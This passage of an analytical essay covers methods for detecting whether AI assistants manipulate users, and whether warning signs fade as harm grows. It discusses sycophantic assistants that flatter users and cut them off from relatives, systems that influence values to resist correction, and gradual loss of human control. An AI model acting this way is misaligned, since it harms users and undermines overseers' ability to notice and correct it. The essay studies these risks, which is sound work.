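Patients improved by 9.3 points when measured against the baseline and by 26.7 when measured against the then-test. But they remembered giving a baseline score 15.7 points lower than the one they actually gave. When McPhail and Haines subtracted this error from the then-test result, the improvement fell to 11.0, close to the baseline figure. On a second measure, based on questions about topics such as pain and mobility, the baseline and then-test results differed by a clinically meaningful amount for 84 patients before the correction and for 8 after it. McPhail and Haines conclude that faulty memory explained much of the difference.

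This result is less impressive than it seems because the two measures are so closely related. The corrected change is (now − then-test) + (remembered score − real score), and the baseline change is (now − real score), so they differ only by (remembered score − then-test). They therefore agree whenever patients give the same answer to "How were you?" and "What did you say?", which they answered one after the other. Patients may have given the same answer because their standards had not changed, but they may also have failed to distinguish the questions or repeated themselves.

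The third question could still help with Ruth, who scored herself 7 on both dates.

| Ruth's January self, rated in June | Score she remembers giving | Then-test change | Corrected change | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | −2 | −2 | Her standard has changed |
| 9 | 9 | −2 | 0 | Her memory is wrong |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Nothing changed, or her memory has drifted |

The first pattern is the most informative, because Ruth remembers her old score correctly and now thinks it was too low. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because she may have forgotten her score and guessed it from her present view of her old self, in which case her standard could have changed as well. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery patients, concludes that no valid method yet separates a changed standard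 from a faulty memory. The study disregarded discrepancies smaller than 10 points out of 100, to allow for errors of memory.

### Rating the same strangers twice

Another approach, which doesn't rely on memory, is to ask respondents to rate short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale they use for themselves. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reviews how wellbeing researchers have used vignettes to compare people who may use a scale differently. Women usually report higher wellbeing than men, but Montgomery found that they also rate the people in vignettes higher. After she corrected for this, women's wellbeing was lower than men's.

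Researchers could also use vignettes to compare Ruth with herself. In one vignette, Maya asks an assistant before she answers any message from her family. In another, Leo asks an assistant about hard decisions and sometimes overrules it.

| Independence of judgement | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 3 | 5 |
| Leo | 5 | 7 |
| Ruth herself | 7 | 7 |

The descriptions have not changed, so Ruth now rates two points more generously. Her 7 in June corresponds to a 5 in January. She used to place herself above Leo and now places herself level with him.

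This calculation needs two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, normally means that all respondents understand a described situation in the same way. Here it means that Ruth understands it in the same way on both dates. The second, response consistency, means that she uses the scale in the same way for herself and for strangers. Benjamin and colleagues report that formal tests in wellbeing surveys have generally rejected these assumptions, although the correction may still improve the estimates. People may fill in missing details from their own lives. By June, Ruth might imagine that Maya's family is toxic and that Maya is wise to get advice. Her new rating would then be a sign of influence, but would not justify taking two points off her own score.

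Questions on unrelated subjects can help distinguish these cases. Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking people to rate how dark a circle is, a judgment an assistant is unlikely to have affected. If Ruth's ratings of circles stay the same while Maya's score rises, Ruth has not simply started giving higher numbers. Lacey and colleagues reasoned this way about patients, who rated life with their own disease more highly than healthy people did but rated life with other diseases the same. The patients seemed to view their own disease differently rather than use the scale differently.

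### A group without the assistant

Researchers can test whether the assistant caused a change by randomly assigning some people to use it and others to use a different one or none. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the assistant is probably the cause. Participants don't have to explain what influenced them, which Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest people do badly.

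The comparison fails if people without the assistant use another one at home, or if people who dislike the assistant drop out. A trial that lasts three weeks may miss a change that takes six months. Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If scores rose 30 points for 2% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would rise by 0.6 points, which few trials could detect. A baseline would help researchers look separately at people who seemed susceptible before the trial.

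Random assignment does not prevent response shift either. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warns that even a true experiment can give invalid results if the treatment changes the standard people judge by, because the control group's standard stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, for example, could not show whether flattery had raised users' standards or worsened their friendships. Giving both groups the same vignettes and counting events such as visits and phone calls would help to separate these explanations.

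### Time away and later regret

Some people have used an assistant for so long that it is too late to record what they thought before they started. Researchers can instead randomly choose half of a group of users to stop for a month, then have everyone rate the assistant and their own views again. A user who has spent a month without an assistant agreeing with her every night may begin to judge by her older standards. This works only if the influence fades when the conversations stop.

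Ruth's views might not change if she gave up the assistant, because she could still be estranged from her brother, with no visits to change her mind about him. If her views stayed the same, researchers could not tell whether the assistant had done lasting damage or had helped her to see something true. The people who agree to stop are probably also the least attached to the assistant. In the first week, a user may mostly miss the company, as many people missed GPT-4o, so researchers should ask more than once.

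Researchers can also ask about regret months later, and these questions work best when they concern one decision. Suppose Ruth skips her brother's birthday in March, and in September a researcher asks, "Would you make the same decision again?" The delay gives her time to see the consequences, and she doesn't have to come forward on her own initiative. But a person who still holds the standard the assistant gave her won't regret the decision, and people also defend decisions they cannot undo. Others regret following good advice because it turned out badly. Researchers therefore need to ask the same question of people who used a different assistant. They also need to contact people who closed their accounts, since the users with the most to regret may be among them.

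### Friends and relatives

A friend of Ruth's can notice a change that Ruth cannot, and the assistant has not shaped the friend's standards. In January, Ruth would name two people and agree to let researchers question them that month and again in June. If she chose them in June, she might pick only people who shared her new opinion of her family. The questions should concern things they can observe, such as how often she calls, whether she asks what they think, and how she talks about her brother.

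This assumes that friends and relatives see enough of Ruth and judge fairly. Allan Brooks's friends saw screenshots of his conversation with ChatGPT and became enthusiastic about his discovery. Relatives may have a stake in the answer. If Ruth's mother was controlling, she might describe her daughter's new independence as damage. Researchers should therefore include someone outside the family and treat their reports as evidence that Ruth changed, not as a verdict on whether she should have.

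### Ratings after the truth comes out

Researchers can also tell users how an assistant influenced them and ask them to rate the same conversation again. If only the users' knowledge has changed, a lower rating suggests that their earlier approval depended on not knowing about the influence.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a small trial in which 24 people each had four conversations with an AI persuader. In some, the AI secretly adapted to signals from their bodies. Before people knew this, they rated the AI's persuasiveness at 3.75 on average with the sensing and 2.33 without it. After they were told, the difference shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be due to chance. However, people rated new conversations after the disclosure instead of re-rating the old ones, and the new ones always came last, so fatigue or familiarity may have affected the ratings.

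Telling people the truth afterwards may also be too late. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants rated the advice lower once they learned the truth, but those who had received no warning during the conversation still rated it higher than those who had been warned.

An earlier warning also lets researchers measure its effect on opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two notices that were identical except that one also disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade. This addition reduced persuasion by 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). People who saw it also scored 0.71 points higher afterwards on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them.

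Researchers would also need to test the notice with an honest assistant, as with DISARM. Disclosure would do little to help a user like Ruth, whose standards have changed.

### Asking which changes a person would accept

In January, Ruth could have said in advance which changes she would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how they change. Ruth might be happy to become firmer with her mother by thinking the matter through, but not by hearing every evening that she was right.

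Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems, which choose the films or posts a person sees, should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. For an assistant, researchers could ask new users to mark a list of possible changes as welcome or unwelcome, and later compare their answers with the changes that occurred.

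This requires someone to foresee the changes, and it can rule out good ones. Daniel at fourteen might have marked a love of string quartets as unwelcome. Ashton and Franklin also point out that a system could first change a user's meta-preferences and then obtain her sincere consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but do not know how hard it would be to change them. Recording the list before the first conversation prevents the system from influencing what is on it.

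The list also needs to cover where the changes could lead, because Ruth could welcome each step and still end up with an estrangement she would have refused in January.

### Comparison with public deliberation

All of these methods except the reports from friends measure the change against some version of the user's own standards. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses an outside standard, the deliberative poll. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and give their opinions again. Hewitt and colleagues reason that people can agree this is a fair way to change minds even if they disagree about the policies.

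The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted from 2019 to 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and the rules for chatbots. They asked 4,088 people in the United States to each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the change in the original poll.

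The changes tended to go in the same direction, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel. They take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial.

The AI conversations did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. In the polls, the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale. After the AI conversations, the gap hardly changed (+0.03) and opinions became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than among people who discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered people's existing views, as political opponents would not, but they did not test this.

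Users' ratings were again a poor guide to influence. People rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most qualities, but the researchers found no overall difference in how the models changed opinions.

The standard is neutral in that nobody decides beforehand which way opinions ought to move. But someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". They also note that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. Half of the topics came from a forum on chatbots that has Meta in its name, and Meta has an interest in how people want chatbots to behave.

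A more basic difficulty is that two processes can move opinions in the same direction by different means. If deliberation increased support for nuclear power, a chatbot that invented safety statistics might increase it too and so score well, while one that gave people better information than the experts had might score badly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ and that a model could improve on deliberation, and they advise against training models to match the polls. Their comparison could flag unusual influence on public questions, but it cannot establish that the influence respected people's judgement. It also cannot be used for a personal question such as whether Ruth should see her brother, on which no one has held a deliberative poll.

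### The smallest combination that would support a claim

To make a valid complaint, a user must notice a change, trace it to the system, judge it unwelcome, and report it. Someone must then count the report. Each method fixes problems with only some of these steps.

| Method | Steps it helps with | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Noticing | A changed rating scale |
| Then-test | Noticing | Memory that has drifted, or a standard the assistant supplied |
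| Vignettes | Noticing | A new understanding of the people described |
| Random assignment | Tracing | A short trial, or harm confined to a few users |
| Withdrawal | Judging | Influence that outlasts the break |
| Delayed questions about regret | Judging, saying | A standard that is still changed |
| Friends and relatives | Noticing, saying | Their own interests, or too little contact |
| Disclosure | Noticing, tracing, sometimes judging | General distrust of AI |
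| Wishes recorded in advance | Judging | Changes that nobody foresaw or understood |
| *DeliberationBench* | Judging, for public questions | The same result by worse means |

None of these methods ensures that anyone will take the results into account. To ensure that, a company would have to publish in advance which findings would make it change the product, and let outsiders hold the data.

A claim of manipulation needs evidence that people changed, that the assistant caused the change, and that it did so by bypassing their judgement. One experiment with a baseline, random assignment and disclosure could provide all three. Participants would first record their views, rate the same vignettes and say which changes they would accept. Researchers would then randomly assign them to the suspect assistant or to one that changes minds by giving sound reasons. Half of each group would see a notice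 saying that the assistant might tend to agree with them. After several months, everyone would answer the same questions again, and researchers would record some behaviour, such as how often people visited their families.

Suppose that, without the notice, each assistant moved opinions by 10 points. If the notice cut this to 3 points for the suspect assistant and 9 for the other, much of the suspect assistant's influence would have depended on people not knowing about it, which would support a claim of manipulation. If the notice cut both to 3, it would more likely have made people distrust any assistant. If it changed neither, the experiment would not show manipulation, though the notice might have been too vague to help people see the influence.

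The wishes people recorded beforehand would show whether they had wanted the change, which matters for harm but is not needed to show manipulation. A then-test, a month's break and a worried friend could strengthen the case, but even together they would not show that the assistant caused the change. Even the full experiment would support a claim only about the assistant's average effect on its users, not about its effect on Ruth.

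## Whether warning signs fade as the harm grows

An experiment like this takes months, and usually nobody pays for one until they suspect a problem. The suspicion often starts with a correction signal, which is any sign that leads a developer, regulator or market to change a harmful system. According to the slow-failure claim, correction signals weaken as the harm they should reveal grows, so nobody corrects the harm in time.

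### Getting what you measure

The claim draws on an essay about how AI could do lasting damage without a sudden disaster. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. This person can try many ways of persuading Bob and repeat whatever works. Trial and error is much less use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. The first part of the essay builds on this difference:

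1. Trial and error works better for goals that people can measure quickly, such as higher reported life satisfaction, than for goals they can't, such as a good life.
2. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies.
3. Companies, police forces and governments will therefore aim AI at measurable substitutes for what they want. Some of these substitutes are reports, such as complaints or people's stated sense of security.
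4. Under enough pressure, the substitutes come apart from the real aims. Police who use AI to reduce complaints end up suppressing them or giving people a false sense of security.
5. At first, people notice and choose better substitutes. As the systems become more complex, people need AI for this job too, and they judge that AI by measurable results as well. In the end, the systems work against large attempts to fix the problem.

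Christiano concludes that people would gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that things had gone wrong.

In *What failure looks like*, many people still have a vague sense that something is wrong, and some push hard for reform, but their efforts are poorly aimed. Ruth might likewise tell a pollster that technology is bad for families and give her assistant a thumbs-up the same evening. Correction signals can therefore weaken because people complain less, or because they complain as much as ever without identifying the cause.

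The fourth premise can hold even if nobody means to hide anything. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about AI training, explains that when raters catch a misleading answer, they rate it low, and training makes such answers rarer. But training also reinforces the misleading answers they miss. The misleading answers that survive are therefore the ones raters are worst at catching.

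### Why people might not change course

Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives five reasons why people might let such a situation become permanent. Organisations that give up a harmful system may lose ground to those that keep it. People who profit from it will lobby against restrictions. People will also be unsure whether anything is wrong, because AI will be improving the figures they use to judge progress, and critics may have only a vague feeling to offer against those figures. Society may come to depend on the systems and stop training the people who could replace them. The systems may also resist being changed, for example by influencing what people value and how they see the world.

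Clarke gives the example of a police AI whose goal is to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It would have no reason to run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because the campaign would not reduce complaints in time. But it might give better protection to people who don't complain.

Some police departments in the United States have already had this problem. Many use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the results affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke says this led to widespread under-reporting of crime. In New York, the recorded crime rate was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

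CompStat supports the claim that measures diverge from what they should measure, but it also shows that outsiders can discover this, since officers told interviewers the truth. Clarke thinks this kind of interference may be harder to catch when machine learning causes it. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah disagrees, because he thinks machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains. Another commenter, Ofer, replies that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Shah accepts that a system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution. Clarke calls the historical evidence far from decisive.

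### Objections and replies

In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented a method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He excluded vinegar, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to common sense. Critics of the slow-failure claim think people normally try a new method on everything, notice where it fails, and stop using it there, as Dantzig did.

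Defenders answer that Dantzig could ignore the computer's advice, whereas an AI system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone notices. They add that Christiano's scenario, in which AI runs most of the economy, has no historical precedent. More importantly for reports, the computer didn't change Dantzig's tastes, so 500 gallons of vinegar looked absurd to him whatever the calculation showed. If it had first made him love vinegar, he might have recommended it to others instead of reporting a problem.

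The critics also argue that a gradual failure should already be visible. Defenders have pointed to algorithms that treat racial groups unfairly, and to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that social media algorithms make people's views more extreme because extreme people click more predictably. But these examples are weak evidence for the slow-failure claim in particular, because people noticed the problems and argued about them in public. Some warning sign worked in every well-known case of harm, so nobody can cite a case in which every sign failed, even if such cases exist.

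*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* raises the further objection that a simple system designed to reduce complaints could not stop researchers from surveying crime victims. To do that, it would have to plan broadly and deceive people deliberately, which would make it the more familiar danger of an AI with goals of its own. Christiano replied in a comment that he had not meant to claim that the systems would be narrow. The slow-failure claim still has to explain why surveys and other outside checks would fail too. Ruth's assistant would not have to suppress a survey, since she would answer it sincerely and favourably, but a survey with a baseline could still reveal how much she had changed.

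### A model of complaints

A simple model shows how much reporting would have to decline to hide a growing harm. Let *h* be the share of users the system has harmed and *r* the chance that a harmed user reports the harm. The share of all users who complain is then *h* × *r*. The figures below are invented. The last column adds false complaints from 1% of unharmed users.

| Stage | Users harmed (*h*) | Chance of a report (*r*) | Valid complaints (*h* × *r*) | All complaints |
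|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 50% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Middle | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Late | 40% | 3% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The number of valid complaints ends close to where it began, although harm has grown twentyfold. The total number of complaints ends slightly lower than it started, because fewer unharmed users remain to make false ones. A company that tracked only the total would conclude that the problem had arisen and then gone away.

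Between any two stages, valid complaints are multiplied by (*h*₂ ÷ *h*₁) × (*r*₂ ÷ *r*₁), where *h* is harm and *r* is the chance of a report. They fall only if the chance of a report shrinks by a larger factor than harm grows. From the early to the middle stage, harm grows fivefold, so the chance of a report would have to drop from 50% to below 10% for complaints to fall. It drops only to 20%, and complaints double. Harm then quadruples, so the chance of a report would have to drop below 5%. It drops to 3%, and complaints fall by 40%.

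This condition is hard to meet. If the share of users harmed rose from 2% to 40% while the chance that a harmed user complains fell from 50% to 10%, complaints would still quadruple, from 1% to 4% of users. Evidence that manipulated users complain less than others is therefore not enough to establish the slow-failure claim, which also requires their reporting rate to fall quickly as harm grows.

However, complaints can also stay flat when newly harmed users remain as ready to complain as ever. Suppose the system harms a further 2% of users every year and nobody recovers. Half of the newly harmed users complain in their first year, while they still judge by their old standards, and none complain after that. The company then receives complaints from 1% of users every year, even though by the end of the tenth year the system has harmed 20%. The company could avoid being misled by counting everyone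 who had ever complained, since that number would have grown steadily to 10%.

### What moves the chance of a report

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) gives a reason to expect that users become less likely to report manipulation as an assistant's influence on them deepens. When an assistant that seems authoritative confirms a belief, the belief becomes harder to correct. The assistant then has more to lose by disagreeing later, so its incentive to keep agreeing grows. The harm lies in the pattern of replies, so each one may be defensible, and Ruth may never receive one bad enough to complain about. This argument describes a mechanism but does not measure how fast complaints decline.

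Other evidence suggests that the chance of a report can stay high or even rise as the harm grows. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), exaggerated or mechanical praise may make people rely on an assistant less or abandon it, and GPT-4o's flattery drew complaints in April 2025. Some people also report deeper harms. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found users who said that ChatGPT induced delusions or addiction, or blamed them for its own limitations. These posts don't show how likely a report is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and said nothing. Publicity may make reports more likely, since people like James can recognise themselves in someone else's story.

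Warnings could increase complaints without reducing harm. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that a label disclosing only that the adviser was an AI changed neither people's opinion of it nor how much its flattering advice influenced them. Labels that described sycophancy and its effects changed people's opinion of the AI but did not reliably reduce its influence. DISARM's more specific warnings reduced influence much more. A general label may not convince people that the danger applies to them, and it doesn't make feeling understood any less pleasant.

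Better ways of collecting complaints would help with the last of the five steps, counting them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a standing system where users of a particular AI product can report harm, so that analysts can look for patterns that no single report would reveal. But people would still use it only when they believed the AI had harmed them, so Ruth would not appear in its records.

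### Relatives, journalists and rival products

The model so far includes only complaints from harmed users. Correction signals as a whole can fade only if people who do not share those users' changed standards also stop noticing the harm, or if what they report no longer affects whether the problem is corrected.

Relatives are the closest of these people to the user. Suppose each harmed user has one close relative, who would report the change 10% of the time, but only if the assistant had not influenced the relative too. If the assistant's influence is spread at random, relatives' reports equal *h* × (1 − *h*) × 10%. As harm rises from 2% to 40% of users, these reports rise from about 0.2% to 2.4%. They begin to fall only after the assistant has influenced more than half of the population. In this example, relatives' reports would reveal growth in harm that was not visible in users' own complaints.

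The result changes if the assistant has also influenced users' relatives, perhaps because families share an account or pass on its advice. If it has influenced 95% of harmed users' relatives in the late stage, relatives' reports fall back to 0.2%. Growing harm can also leave relatives knowing less about it. As the estrangement deepens, Ruth's mother sees less of her daughter and has less chance to notice what is happening.

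Journalists can connect cases that look isolated to the families involved, as they did with chatbot delusions. But someone usually has to bring them a case, and the harm has to be one that readers can recognise. For example, a man who believes he has broken the world's encryption makes a clearer story than a woman who rarely visits her mother.

Competition corrects a harmful product only if customers prefer the better one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of three unlabelled assistants, more than half of the participants chose to continue with the flattering one. If that holds in the market, a company that made its assistant more candid would lose users to its rivals. Competition is the channel of correction most exposed to preference shaping, because it works entirely through what users want. It works better against faults that people dislike, such as praise heavy enough to be irritating.

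### Courts and the European Union's ban

A court can order a company to hand over internal records, which may show what its staff knew and when, without relying on a user's memory. But a lawsuit usually needs a claimant who believes the company did something wrong. Brooks could sue OpenAI because he had stopped believing what ChatGPT told him, whereas a user who still believed it would have no reason to sue.

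Regulators can act without a claimant. The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques substantially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

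Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it, so complaints don't depend on the affected user either. Ruth's mother, a researcher or a rival company could complain. The Act therefore bypasses the first four steps that a manipulated user would otherwise have to complete.

Ruth's mother would have trouble proving her case. The assistant may flatter Ruth only because training rewarded agreement, and the company could argue that this was not "purposefully manipulative". No one can show either that Ruth would have kept visiting her family with a different assistant. But the ban also covers effects on groups of people. A randomised trial could show that one assistant led more users to cut off relatives than another did, even if nobody could tell which users had done so because of the assistant. An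 authority could use this evidence even if no user felt manipulated, but someone would have to run the trial.

The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The experiment with warning labels suggests this rule will do little to reduce the influence of flattery.

### A developer's audit of its own assistant

Developers can look for harmful behaviour that nobody has complained about. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only one conversation per user left about 639,000, and in about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A language model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

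| Type of guidance conversation | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back against Claude | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

Anthropic focused on relationships because that subject had the most sycophantic conversations. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, as Ruth's assistant did.

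A user's objection can make an assistant less fair instead of correcting it. People objected to what Claude said in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Some criticised its first assessment or gave it a lot of one-sided detail, and Claude was more likely to be sycophantic in conversations with pushback. Anthropic thinks that pressure from the user makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. If Ruth had protested when the assistant was fair to her brother, her protest might have made it unfair to him for the rest of that evening.

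Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the new models, the researchers had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

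This is evidence against the strongest form of the slow-failure claim. Anthropic found a fault that users tend to reward, in the area where it was most common, and its next model had less of it. No user had to recognise that Claude had changed her. But Anthropic notes that many things differ between generations of models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

The audit is also not fully independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading and might share a blind spot with the model it graded, which belongs to the same family, although people checked a small subset of its judgements. The conversations for the final test came from users who had rated a reply, so Ruth's approval could have supplied useful evidence, but a user who never rates anything could not have contributed. Like Sharma and colleagues' study, the audit could not follow anyone over time, and it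 could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after receiving guidance.

Outside researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, but they depend on companies for conversation logs and access to older models. Their experiments also need a comparison group. If nearly everyone had used similar assistants since childhood, researchers could still compare one assistant with another, but they would struggle to find people whose standards no assistant had influenced.

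### When the same influence reaches every channel

Outside channels work because the people in them judge by standards the system hasn't changed. These channels all weaken at once if the same system influences the family, the journalist and the official, or if all three use it for their work. ChatGPT influenced Brooks's friends, for example.

Shared influence can also build up over time, because assistants learn partly from material that people produce under their influence. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, an AI affects what people believe, people affect one another, and developers retrain the AI on the results. The model's long-run behaviour depends only on the average distortion in people's beliefs and the distortion in the AI.

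Whether an error fades or grows depends on the strength of this loop. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each unit of error in the AI adds 0.8 units of error to people's beliefs, and each unit of error in their beliefs adds 0.9 units to the next version of the AI. The error then shrinks to 72% of its size every round and eventually disappears. If the 0.8 were 1.2, the error would grow by 8% every round. In that case, later complaints would come from people whose beliefs had shifted along with the AI, and an audit that used the new AI as a judge would inherit the error. Training on sources that don't depend on the AI, such as court records or old surveys, would weaken the loop.

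The people in outside channels can also lose their skills. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites research in which AI tools at first helped people detect misinformation, but long use made them significantly worse at detecting it without the tools. A regulator that relied on AI to find manipulation might similarly become worse at finding it unaided. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that replacing those people with AI could weaken both this protection and people's deliberate control over the institutions. An automated complaints office, for example, would have no clerk to notice repeated complaints from the same family.

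The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a different future, in which people and organisations keep control and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. If so, more people could be in a position to notice faults as AI use grows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. If progress paused, institutions would have more time to catch up.

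### Data that could settle the question

To test the slow-failure claim, researchers have to measure harm without using complaints, then count how many of the harmed people complain. A company could run the same randomised trial every year. Participants would first name the relatives they wanted to stay close to, then use either the company's current assistant or a more candid one for several months.

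Suppose that in the first year 12% of people with the current assistant cut off one of these relatives, compared with 4% of those with the candid one. The extra harm is 8 percentage points. If 2% of the first group and 1% of the second complain, the extra complaints are 1 point, or about one for every eight harmed users. Suppose the extra harm rises to 16 points in a later year. If extra complaints have risen to 2 points, users are reporting harm at the same rate as before. If they have fallen below 1 point, the chance of a report has fallen faster than harm has risen, as the slow-failure claim requires.

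In the same trial, researchers could ask relatives what they had noticed. If relatives reported more as the harm grew, the claim that warning signs fade would be wrong for relatives' reports, even if users themselves had stopped complaining. Researchers could also give the current assistant to every member of some families and to only one member of others. If relatives were much less likely to report a change when they used the assistant too, that would be direct evidence that shared influence weakens outside checks. Participants would have to consent, and the researchers would have to stop if anyone came to serious harm.

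Existing records don't allow this test. Approval of Claude and the potential for distortion have both risen, as we would expect if the claim were true, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that a sudden, obvious fault can lead to a quick correction, but it provides little evidence about faults that develop slowly.

Developers could help by publishing when each serious fault began, who first complained about it and when, and when they fixed it. A single record would prove little, because it would omit faults that nobody has found. Regular audits that apply new tests to old conversations would find some of these. If the audits kept finding faults that had been widespread for years without a complaint, and the largest faults had gone unnoticed for longest, the slow-failure claim would have strong support. If larger faults were consistently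 found sooner, the claim would probably be wrong.
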